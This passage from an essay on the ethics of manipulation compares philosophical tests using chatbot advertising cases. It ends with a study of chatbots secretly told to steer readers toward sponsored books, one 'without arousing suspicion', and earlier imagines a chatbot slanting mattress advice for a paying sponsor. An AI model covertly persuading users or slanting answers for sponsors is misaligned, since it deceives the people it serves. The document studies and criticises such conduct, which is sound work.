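However, people often notice manipulation while it is happening. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses another of Barnhill's cases. Janice has booked a trip, and her father spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing, just as parents know what a child is doing when he nags for an ice cream. In a digital case that Klenk adds, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why and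 tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk rejects the test, but first sets out a dilemma that its defenders could use in reply. If Janice sees what her father is doing and is still free to travel, she has stayed at home willingly, perhaps for a poor reason. If she isn't free, he has coerced her. Either way, he hasn't manipulated her. But many people can resist a guilt trip only with an effort that nobody should have demanded of them, and neither willing choice nor coercion describes what happens to them.

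Klenk also objects that, on this test, someone who notices an attempt at manipulation hasn't been manipulated. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking what the customer's colleagues would think if they saw him in the expensive model. On this test, the salesman has manipulated a customer who doesn't see through the question but not one who does, although he behaves the same way with both. The test therefore puts part of the burden on the victim, and Klenk fears that governments would rather educate the public than restrain the salesmen.

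One could answer that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, as a thief can attempt a robbery and fail. That seems right, although Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reserve the word "manipulation" for influence that stays hidden. But this answer doesn't help with Janice's father, who isn't trying to hide anything. Requiring the manipulator to hide his intentions doesn't help either, since a teenager who nags for a phone makes it clear what she wants.

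Hidden influence is also common where nobody is manipulating anyone. A doctor has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. A chatbot that lists five hotels has to put one at the top. Hiddenness is therefore a reason to suspect manipulation, but it is neither necessary for manipulation nor enough to prove it.

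### Trickery

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief so that Othello will think his wife is unfaithful. Several philosophers use Iago as their model of a manipulator and define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind. Claudia Mills, for example, holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

Robert Noggle proposed a wider version in 1996. In his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. An ad could therefore manipulate people without saying anything false, for example by making them dwell on a very rare disease.

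This test explains differences that the others don't explain. In a companion to the holiday case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father makes her feel so guilty that she returns it. He uses the same method and emotion, but Barnhill calls only the holiday case manipulation. Noggle's test separates the two cases because guilt is an appropriate response to stealing but an excessive one to going on holiday. Under the same test, describing a famine vividly isn't manipulation if the listener had been giving the famine too little thought.

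Supporters disagree about whose standards count. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his vitamin pills cure tiredness and persuades a customer to buy them. In Mills's and Noggle's versions, he isn't manipulating her, because he thinks he is giving her a true belief. Others judge by what is true or reasonable, so his honest mistake doesn't excuse him. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The choice matters for chatbots because it is doubtful that a program has its own standards for what people should believe.

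Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. In one of her hypothetical cases, an adviser gets a president to approve harsh policies by telling him, sincerely, that looking tough will win him re-election. The president becomes more selfish than he should be, but the adviser has only appealed to his interests. Barnhill therefore adds that the person influenced must fall short of the ideals in a way that typically isn't in their own interest, or probably isn't on this occasion.

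The definition is also too narrow, because some clear cases of manipulation involve little trickery. A child who nags his parents for an ice cream doesn't give them any false beliefs, and their irritation is appropriate. One reply, based on a suggestion by Michael Cholbi, is that constant nagging wears people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their values, and that these intentions are also faulty.

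### Interference with a person's reasons

Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo look at how well people respond to the reasons they have. Gorin defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Suppose the converted convent is the best hotel for the woman travelling to Lisbon, but an ad gets her to book it by hinting that a cheaper room would end her marriage. Renzo could call this manipulation even though she chose well.

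This approach is attractive because it lets us treat manipulation as hostile to reason while accepting that the victim still thinks. On Renzo's view, the manipulator needs the victim to think because he works through her ability to reason.

A job candidate who wears a smart suit to an interview is a problem for Gorin's version. He hopes the suit will make an impression, although one day's clothes are poor evidence of how he will work. That looks like influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, but few people would call it manipulation. Renzo can reply that the candidate isn't trying to make the employer choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder problem for both versions, which is how to decide which reasons count. The woman has a financial reason to take a cheap room and perhaps a romantic one to take the convent. Until we know how the two compare, we can't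 tell whether an ad that emphasizes romance has led her away from her reasons or towards them.

### Pressure and mistakes

Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but possible, so this isn't coercion. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably expect the person to resist.

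The pressure test correctly counts nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail as manipulation, but Iago is a clear counterexample because he manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most of those who hold this view reply that pressure is one kind of manipulation and trickery is another. But the grey area between persuasion and coercion is large, and *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* warns that an influence isn't manipulative merely because it falls there. In one of the earliest analyses, published in 1978, Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist.

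Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain why we use one word for both. In his book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, an explanation he returned to in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). The victim of trickery adopts a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. The victim of pressure acts against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. A father acts akratically if he buys the ice cream while still thinking his son shouldn't have it.

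The account depends on the claim that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia. The doctor's patient is a difficult case for this claim. He may reasonably decide that a good relationship with his doctor is worth a few pills, in which case he has acted on his judgement and made no mistake. Noggle could say that this patient has accepted a bargain, and that the doctor manipulates only those who give in while thinking they shouldn't. But then two patients could hear the same words and do the same thing, and an observer couldn't tell which of them had been manipulated. Cohen also doubts the claim about akrasia, and he and Noggle comment on each other's theories in a debate published in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

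### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk shifts attention from the victim to the manipulator. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether the method will reveal to that person any reasons she may have for it.

The second condition concerns the method, not the outcome. A salesman may sincerely believe that a car is right for his customer and still act manipulatively, if he flatters her because flattery sells and would do so whether or not it told her anything about the car. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but he switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "carelessness"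 suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan with great care.

This test covers cases of open manipulation, which the hidden-influence test misses. Janice's father is careless in Klenk's sense if he chose to make her feel guilty because it works, whether or not she notices. The salesman is still manipulative when a customer sees through him. The test also suits advertising, because companies often choose between ads by measuring which one sells more, and we can examine whether they consider anything else.

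Klenk's test is weak because it covers so much. Parents who distract a toddler with a toy at bedtime would count as manipulative, since they aren't trying to reveal reasons for going to sleep. The man with the cologne probably would too. Klenk accepts such results. He treats manipulation as morally neutral, suspects that much of it is permissible, and allows that coercion may be one form of it. His position is consistent, but anyone who uses his test to criticise an ad also has to explain why the advertiser's indifference to revealing reasons is wrong in that case.

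### A cluster without a boundary

After so many counterexamples, one may suspect that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that many conditions bear on whether something is manipulative, including deception, pressure and ulterior motives, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Cohen developed a fuller theory of this kind in 2025. He argues that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine, and that several features make this comparison more or less apt:

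- The influencer intends to work on the person in this mechanical way.
- The influence gets into the person's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It isn't transparent.
- It has effects that the person doesn't want.
- It departs from what one would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees. Some cases are clearly persuasion and others clearly manipulation, but there is no sharp line between the two.

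Counterexamples to such a theory are almost impossible to find, which is also a reason to distrust it. Barnhill acknowledged this when she joked that she would fall back on Ackerman's view once her audience had raised seventeen counterexamples to her own. Two judges could agree on every feature of an ad and still disagree about whether it is manipulative, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Jongepier and Klenk give the best reply, with a borrowed comparison to geologists, who study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes one.

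Barnhill has since proposed a way to avoid the problem. According to Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she advises philosophers to find out what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and then to consider whether that kind of influence is a problem and why. If someone objects that an ad used what they had said about their illness, we can discuss that objection without first deciding whether the ad was manipulative.

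### When nobody meant to manipulate

Marcia Baron finds it strange for someone to make an apology like "I'm sorry I manipulated you. I didn't mean to, and I had no idea I was doing it," because manipulation seems to require some intention. Gorin and Renzo build intention into their definitions, as Noggle did in 1996. But an advertising system that learns from sales could start to exploit people who are upset without any engineer having planned it, as in the earlier example of the luxury hotels. Philosophers have offered several ways to deal with such a system.

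One option is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. The system then manipulates, but a sunny day that puts people in the mood to spend might manipulate them too. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* avoids this by requiring only that the influence isn't accidental, which includes recommender systems and generative AI but not the weather.

One option is to keep the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Under that test, the system doesn't manipulate anyone. This fits the usual link between manipulation and blame, but it would reward companies for not looking closely at what their software had learned.

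Some philosophers use the word "manipulation" loosely, saying that machines manipulate in an extended sense or that their influence is "manipulation-like". This is an honest description, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is objectionable.

A test can look at the people behind the system. Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about the method. Klenk's criterion of indifference is similar. On either view, we can trace the manipulation to designers who told the software to increase sales and took too little care over the methods it might find.

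A good test starts from the victim. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a robot, Othello's beliefs would be just as badly formed, so we can say what happened to Othello without deciding what a robot can intend. Critics may object that flirting can manipulate someone without injustice, but Klenk answers that the injustice may be small.

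The appeal to designers works best for advertising, because an advertising company intends people to buy things and decides what its software should reward, even if it didn't plan the method. That excuse weakens once a researcher or an employee points out that the system targets people who are upset, because a company that carries on has then chosen to do so. The appeal is harder to make when the influence emerges from many companies and users together, as Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argue that some manipulation on social media does. There may then be no single designer whose carelessness explains it.

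### When and why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator may surely play on a captured terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb. Some say this is wrong in one respect but outweighed by the lives at stake, while others say it isn't wrong at all. Baron combines the two views, holding that there is a presumption against manipulation, which a good enough reason can outweigh and which doesn't apply in some settings, such as a bluff in a game.

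In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong, arguing that it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and overcome their inhibitions where argument would fail. On Cohen's broad definition, a host who quietly puts a nervous guest at ease is manipulating her, but is also doing her a kindness. The argument is persuasive for hosts and guests but less so for advertisers, who aim to sell something and so can't assume that what helps the sale is good for the buyer.

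Harm is the obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong, but it can't be the only one. People who are manipulated may spend too much or stay in bad relationships, but people also object to manipulation that benefits them. If benefiting people were enough to make manipulation acceptable, there would be no debate about nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented that steer people towards better decisions.

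Many writers, including Susser and colleagues, therefore appeal to autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. Sarah Buss gives two reasons to doubt this. First, a manipulator doesn't take away his victim's choice, and usually needs her to make one. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't want a life without any manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. One reply to the first point is that a woman with false beliefs about a hotel still chooses, but is less able to get what she wanted. A reply to the second is that the flirtation an autonomous person would welcome may not be the wrongful kind of manipulation. Both replies seem sound, but they shift the argument from whether she chose to how good her information and conditions were when she did.

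Renzo's explanation draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. A manipulator uses his victim's reasoning for his own purposes, whereas a thief uses her property. Renzo extends this to manipulation for the victim's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an aim on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This explains why people feel violated when they find out they were manipulated, even if they have lost nothing. Noggle's view that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad explains that feeling less well, since we often make mistakes without feeling that anyone has wronged us.

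Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is not wrong as such, and that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her critics ask her to identify such a right in every clear case without inventing rights for the purpose. With chatbots, one plausible candidate is a right that advisers won't use what people confide in them against them. If people have that right, a company that uses what someone said about her depression to sell her something may breach it, whether or not we call that manipulation. Patricia Greenspan similarly holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and a person may reasonably expect more candour from something that offers her advice than from a billboard.

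*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so an outsider who replaces their choices is likely to choose worse for them. Years of chats could narrow that gap, but a company that knows a customer well doesn't necessarily want what is good for her, so the argument doesn't justify letting it choose for her.

### Which test suits which judge

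The tests call for different evidence, and not everyone can get it.

| Test | What the judge has to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether users know, or could easily find out, what is influencing them | Surveys and experiments with users |
| Trickery | Whether the ad leaves users with false beliefs, misplaced emotions or skewed attention | The ad, and what users think after seeing it |
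| Interference with reasons | Whether someone meant users to respond badly to their own reasons | Internal plans and messages |
| Pressure | Whether refusing is awkward or unpleasant, though possible | The conversation, and the user's experience of it |
| Mistakes | Whether users chose on a faulty basis or against their own judgement | Regret, returned goods and complaints |
| Carelessness | Whether anyone cared if the method showed users any reasons | Selection rules, training goals and internal tests |
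| Cluster | How many of the features are present, and how strongly | All of these places |

A regulator has to treat similar companies alike and prove its case to a court. A test for hidden influence has a clear advantage because researchers can measure what users notice without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking. But if a regulator used only that test, a company could keep running a frightening ad by labelling it. A test for trickery would catch some of these ads, if the regulator judges claims by whether they are true, not by whether the company believed them. A test that requires intent would be hard to prove against software that learned its methods from sales data. Under a test based on a cluster of features, a company couldn't know in advance how many features would count as an offence.

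Cass Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition of manipulation is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes defining it as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition covers hidden influence and trickery without requiring either, but courts would have a lot to decide about what "respect" means.

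The carelessness test is the most useful one for a company checking its own ads before release. The company knows what its software rewards and can change it. It can also ask whether it would still choose an ad that sold just as well but gave users no reason to buy. If it would, it is already acting manipulatively on Klenk's account, and it should then examine who might suffer. Noggle's mistake test is a good check afterwards, because regret and returned goods can reveal a problem that nobody intended. A company that already labels its ads learns less from the hidden-influence test, and may be tempted to choose it for that reason.

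A user has the least evidence about the system and the most about herself. She can't see whether an influence is hidden from her, but she often knows when something is pressing her or when she is about to act against her own judgement. The trickery test also lets her ask whether she is as worried as the facts warrant, or only as worried as the ad is meant to make her. She can use Cohen's features as warning signs, since she doesn't have to prove anything before she closes the chat. She may also wrongly suspect a trick in an ad that simply recommends the right hotel for her.

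## Applying the tests to particular advertisements

People argued about whether advertising manipulates long before chatbots carried ads. They were thinking of posters, magazines and television, which show everyone the same ad, so only some of their arguments apply to ads chosen based on private conversations.

### The older dispute

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that businesses produce both goods and the desire for them, and that the main function of advertising is to create desires. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding him the goods would make sense, but if he had bred the demons himself, he might wonder whether he needed fewer demons rather than more goods.

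Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that hardly anyone would want music, art or knowledge if other people hadn't awakened the desire. Yet we don't think a love of music is any less a person's own for that. This refutes the claim that a desire is suspect just because someone else caused it. But it doesn't show that every way of causing a desire is acceptable, since a hypnotist could make a child want to practise the piano just as a teacher could.

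Later critics therefore looked at methods, mostly those of ads that sell by something other than information. Tom Beauchamp placed these ads between rational persuasion and coercion, in a broad class of manipulation. According to Villarán (2015), in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, that class includes temptation, emotional pressure and "strong offers". Roger Crisp objected to subliminal messages, constant repetition and ads that link a product to an unconscious wish for sex or power. In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), he argued that such ads manipulate people without their knowledge and for no good reason. He thought that most of us don't want to be treated like that, so we would disown the resulting desire if we knew where it came from. He made an exception for actors, who also influence an audience through unconscious signals, because the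 audience has come for that.

Crisp was answering Robert Arrington, who defended advertisers in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982). Arrington held that a desire is a person's own if she is content to have it when she thinks about it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal often fails this test. He thought most desires caused by ads pass, since people buy the same things again without regret. He also denied that ads control people, because they usually work only on those who already want something, such as youth or adventure. He accepted some exceptions, such as a man who buys a sports car because of a television ad while knowing that his family will go short of food.

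In *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* (1997), Michael Phillips accepted that manipulative ads would probably be unethical if they worked as critics say. But he collected a large body of evidence that critics greatly overestimate how powerful such ads are.

Galbraith's and Hayek's arguments don't depend on what an advertiser knows about any one person. Beauchamp's and Crisp's don't either, since a cinema can flash a message on the screen without knowing who is in the audience. Personal information would only make it easier to reach a person's unexamined wishes.

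The defences of advertising depend more on the advertiser knowing little about each person. Arrington's advertiser hopes that some people in a large audience already want adventure, whereas a chatbot company can wait until a particular user mentions it. Arrington defines controlling someone's action as intending to bring about every condition for it that is not already met. A company that waits until the conditions are right does not control the user under this definition, which suggests that the definition is too narrow for personalised ads. Phillips's evidence is too old to show how strongly an ad chosen using someone's private chats affects her.

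The economist Philip Nelson's defence of advertising, which Arrington also discusses, has a similar problem. Nelson argued that heavy advertising is a sign of quality, because it wouldn't pay to keep advertising a bad product. Television viewers can see that an ad runs every night, but a chatbot user can't tell whether an ad is reaching millions of people or only her.

Durham complained in *Information, persuasion, and control in moral appraisal of advertising strategy* (1984) that the whole debate leaves out what advertisers commonly do. The best remedy is to look at particular ads.

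### Six ads for one user

Carol is an invented user who has told a chatbot a lot about herself. In March she said she couldn't sleep. In May she lost her job at a dental practice, and since then she has often asked how to deal with $6,000 of credit card debt. Suppose she sees the following six promotions.

1. **The mattress ad.** Carol asks which mattresses suit people who sleep on their side. A labelled ad for a mattress appears below the answer.
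2. **The recipe-chat ad.** The same mattress ad appears when she asks for a pasta recipe, because the company has used her old chats about insomnia.
3. **The supplement ad.** At two in the morning, a labelled ad for a sleep supplement asks how many more nights her heart can take. The software has learned that she is more likely to buy at that hour.
4. **The slanted answer.** Carol asks the chatbot to compare three mattresses. It mentions complaints about sagging for two of them but not for the third, which has had just as many. The maker of the third has paid for this, and nobody tells her.
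5. **The selective comparison.** A labelled ad compares a mattress with two rivals on price, delivery and guarantee, and wins on all three. Everything in it is true, but it leaves out that returning this mattress costs $90, while the rivals take theirs back free.
6. **The loan ad.** After weeks of chats about money, a labelled ad offers Carol $2,000 today at a yearly rate of 120%, which it states clearly. At 10% a month, she would repay about $3,520 in twelve equal instalments.

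ChatGPT already shows ads like the first. The slanted answer would break OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers.

| Promotion | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mattress ad | No | No | No | Probably not |
| 2. Recipe-chat ad | Possibly | No | No | Probably not |
| 3. Supplement ad | Yes, in its timing | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
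| 4. Slanted answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Selective comparison | Probably not | Depends on what it omits | No | Probably |
| 6. Loan ad | Possibly | No, if she understands the cost | Disputed | Probably |

### Why the tests disagree

The mattress ad is about as innocent as advertising gets, but the carelessness test still leaves a small doubt. The ad passes if the company chose it because Carol was asking about mattresses, but if the company would have shown her an online casino had the casino paid more, she got a relevant ad only by luck. Applying the test therefore requires knowing how the company ranks its ads, since two identical ads could receive different verdicts.

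Carol can see the recipe-chat ad but not why it has appeared. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation also requires the influence to exploit a weakness in how she decides, which a plain picture of a mattress with a price hardly does. The case for calling the ad hidden influence is stronger if she can't easily find out that her old chats were involved, and weaker if a menu on the ad tells her.

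The supplement ad fails the trickery test if it makes Carol more afraid than the facts warrant. An accurate warning about a real danger to her health would pass. The ad fails the hidden-influence test because of its timing. Carol can read the frightening sentence, but she can't tell from a "Sponsored" label that the software chose the hour to show it.

Whether the supplement ad pressures Carol depends on which version of the pressure test we use. Nobody will sulk or think less of her if she closes the ad, so it lacks the social penalty that makes nagging and emotional blackmail hard to resist. But under Rudinow's version, pressure means playing on a person's weakness, and the company is doing that if it chose the hour because she would be exhausted.

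The timing is also open to an objection that doesn't depend on any of the four tests. Jiahong Chen and Lucas Miotto, writing in the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, describe a husband who wants his wife to pay more of the household bills so that he can save for a trip with friends. He gives her a spa voucher, cooks her favourite meal while she is out, and asks her once she is relaxed and well fed. He doesn't lie to her or pressure her, but he has arranged her mood to suit his plan. Chen and Miotto compare him to an imaginary social media company, MoodX, that predicts its users' moods and advertises to match.

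Chen and Miotto call this "psychological hijacking", which means using someone's state of mind to serve a plan that is only the hijacker's. Nobody at the company has to intend it. They consider it especially bad when the company had another reasonable way to sell. The supplement company, for example, could have shown Carol the ad at noon. On their account, the timing would be wrong even if every word of the ad were fair. This may be too strict, because it also seems to make it wrong for a restaurant to advertise to people when they are hungry.

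The slanted answer fails three of the tests but passes the pressure test, which is a good reason not to clear an ad just because it passes one. A chatbot has to leave something out of any answer, but that doesn't excuse selecting facts for a sponsor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

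Even if the sponsor's mattress is the best of the three and Carol likes it, she could still complain about how she was led to it. Klenk considers a similar case, a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona has been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago brought him to it.

The selective comparison is the hardest of the mattress cases. Tibor Machan defends this kind of selling in an essay that Vaidya reprints in *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*. He argues that sellers must be honest but needn't tell customers everything, just as philosophers looking for jobs don't list their rejected articles. If a customer asks whether a product is cheaper elsewhere, the shopkeeper may smile and ask whether she wants help taking her business away. But Machan requires sellers to reveal defects in a product's essential function, such as one that makes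 a tyre unsafe on ordinary roads. A fee for returns isn't that kind of defect, so he would probably clear the ad.

The philosopher Shlomo Sher is stricter. Villarán reports that he counts important omissions as deception. By that standard, the ad is trickery if the $90 fee is important, which it may well be for someone with Carol's debts. It would be worse if the company showed the fee to most people but hid it from those whose chats suggested they were short of money. Each version of the ad would be true, and no user could discover the pattern by looking at her own ad.

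The advertisement does better on the hidden-influence test, because everyone expects a seller to choose flattering facts and Carol can look up the rest. It does worse on the carelessness test if the company chose its three comparisons by measuring which ones sold the most mattresses. The comparisons give her reasons, but the company would have used an irrelevant picture instead if that had worked better.

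Machan's defence also depends on who is speaking. He thinks people owe less to strangers in a market than to friends or people they have agreed to help. The defence therefore suits an ad plainly from a mattress company much better than it suits a chatbot's own advice, and OpenAI's Sponsored Agents fall in between.

The loan ad states the loan's price and uses no frightening language, so it passes the trickery test if Carol understands the terms. The pressure on her comes from her creditors, not the lender. But the offer works because she is desperate. One of Beauchamp's rare examples of coercive advertising offers starving people food and medical care in return for their blood. Carol's situation isn't that extreme, but he might well call the loan a strong offer and therefore manipulative.

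"Exploitation" seems a better word, meaning that the lender takes unfair advantage of her need. The main objection to the loan is its price, and that objection would remain even if she had thought the offer over calmly for a week. The ad would more clearly be manipulation if the company held it back until the evening when her messages sounded most frightened. The hidden-influence and carelessness verdicts depend on the same fact, so neither is certain.

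### When the wrong concerns privacy

The recipe-chat ad may wrong Carol even though it probably doesn't manipulate her. She told the chatbot about her insomnia because she wanted help sleeping, and the company used it to sell her something. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Kalle Grill discusses Carissa Véliz's proposal that a product should, by default, collect and keep only the personal data it needs in order to work. Grill adds that the product must need the data to work for the individual user, so funding the service by trading in data doesn't count. The chatbot may need to remember Carol's insomnia to give her sensible advice about coffee, but by this standard, choosing an ad isn't a reason to remember it.

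A privacy wrong concerns how someone obtains, uses or reveals information, while manipulation concerns how an influence works on a person's choices. An ad can therefore wrong someone's privacy without influencing her. Even if Carol ignores the mattress ad, her sister, reading the recipe over her shoulder, might see the words "for people who lie awake" and guess something Carol had kept to herself.

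We can often separate the two by changing one fact at a time. Suppose the supplement company knew nothing about Carol and showed its ad to everyone who used the chatbot at two in the morning. She would have little reason to object on privacy grounds, but the ad would still frighten people more than the facts warrant. Now suppose Carol had knowingly agreed to let the company use her old chats for advertising. Her privacy complaint about the recipe-chat ad would mostly disappear, though a switch she had never noticed would be poor evidence that she agreed. Her complaint about the supplement ad would remain, because she hadn't agreed to let the company frighten her.

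The remedies also differ, since deleting the chats would stop the misuse of her data but leave the supplement ad just as alarming, and rewriting the ad would not stop the misuse.

The two wrongs can still occur together, because a company can use private information to learn where and when someone is easiest to influence. Chen and Miotto distinguish older profiling, which sorts people by lasting interests, from real-time profiling, which tracks passing states such as stress or tiredness. The recipe-chat ad uses the older kind, because the company treats insomnia as a lasting interest in mattresses. If the company used the same chats to work out which night Carol would be too tired to think, the ad would start to resemble the supplement ad.

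### Questions that decide most cases

Nobody can work through four theories for every ad. A few simpler questions are enough to decide most cases, though each can sometimes lead to the wrong answer.

**Would Carol accept the influence if it were explained to her?** Aylsworth argues in *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2020) that an ad may influence someone's desires, even without giving her reasons, if she accepts or would accept the process. Carol would hardly mind being told "you asked about mattresses, so we showed you one", but she would surely mind being told "we waited until two in the morning because you buy more when you're tired and worried". The slanted answer also fails this test, because it depends on her not knowing about the payment.

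However, an influence can survive in the sense that it still works. Crisp thought that people who craved ice cream because of a subliminal message would go on craving it after someone told them why. Likewise, Carol may still need the loan when she knows how the lender found her. We therefore have to ask whether she would approve of the influence, not just whether it would still affect her. Even her approval or disapproval can mislead us. She might disapprove of the recipe-chat ad on privacy grounds, which wouldn't make the ad manipulative. Or she might approve of an ad only because years of advertising have shaped what she approves of, a worry that Aylsworth attributes to Richard Lippke.

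**Does it give her a reason she would accept?** This test comes from Crisp, who thinks we control someone when we get her to act for reasons she couldn't accept as good. The mattress ad passes, and the supplement ad fails if its warning is exaggerated. But the test is too strict on harmless ads that offer a mood instead of a reason. Theodore Levitt, a business professor whom Arrington quotes, argued that people who buy cosmetics want hope as well as lotion. John Waide, who dislikes such ads, admits most people can see that no toothpaste will make them sexy.

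The question also does too little to catch omissions. The selective comparison gives Carol three reasons she would accept, and a slanted answer might do the same. It helps to ask whether she would still find the reasons good enough if she knew what the company had left out.

**Does it use a weakness?** Sher lists emotional, perceptual, cognitive and ethical weaknesses that marketers can play on. The supplement ad uses Carol's fear, and the loan ad uses her desperation. But the same fact about a person can be both a weakness and a need. Insomnia makes Carol easier to frighten, but it also makes a good mattress more useful to her. Vaidya suggests that most people would accept a medicine ad timed for the older viewers likely to need it, but not a stream of snack ads during children's programmes. Chen and Miotto allow that a company could use signs of stress to urge people to get professional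 help, although they think even this needs a justification.

An ad can also wrongly take advantage of a weakness without manipulating anyone. Crisp imagines a liquor store that puts up an informative billboard opposite a rehabilitation centre for alcoholics. Even if the billboard listed only drinks and prices, it would be wrong because of who will read it. The slanted answer, by contrast, manipulates Carol without using anything specific to her, because it relies on the trust that any user might place in an adviser.

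**Whose interest does it serve?** Sunstein (2016) warns in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that manipulated choices may promote the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's. Every paid ad is meant to serve the seller, so the useful question is whether Carol also gains. She may gain from the mattress but probably loses from a supplement that doesn't work.

But a gain doesn't excuse every method. Burton Leiser argued that an ad's morality depends on whether the people it addresses actually need the product, not on the ad's style or content. Villarán replies that this would permit ads that treat women as objects, as long as the product was useful. Even if the supplement did help Carol sleep, the company would still have sold it by frightening her.

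A loss does not prove manipulation either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire suspected that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called certain sales practices manipulative because they considered the customers' choices irrational. An outsider could easily make this mistake about Carol's loan. She may understand that she will repay $3,520 for $2,000, and have decided that this is better than losing her flat.

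## Measuring whether promotion in a chat changes what people buy

A slanted answer like the one Carol got about mattresses matters more if it changes what people buy. Finding out whether it does takes a randomised experiment, because the answer's text doesn't show how people respond to it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one such experiment, which used books.

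### An experiment with 2,012 readers

In January and February 2026, the three Princeton researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it after the study. Software marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, though no publisher had paid for this. Because the software picked these books at random, they were on average as good as the others, and readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

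The readers shopped in one of five ways:

| Version | How it promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search page listed them first, without a label | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot showed them first, without a label and with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | The chatbot had orders to steer readers towards them and not to reveal this | 61.2% |
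| Persuasion with disclosure | The chatbot had orders to steer readers, who got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Hidden persuasion | The chatbot had orders to steer readers without arousing their suspicion | 40.7% |

Placement alone had little effect. The 22.4% for search placement is so close to 20% that chance could easily explain the difference. The 26.8% for chat placement is high enough to suggest a small real effect, but it isn't clearly higher than the search figure. The two differ by 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from −3.9 to 12.7, which includes zero.

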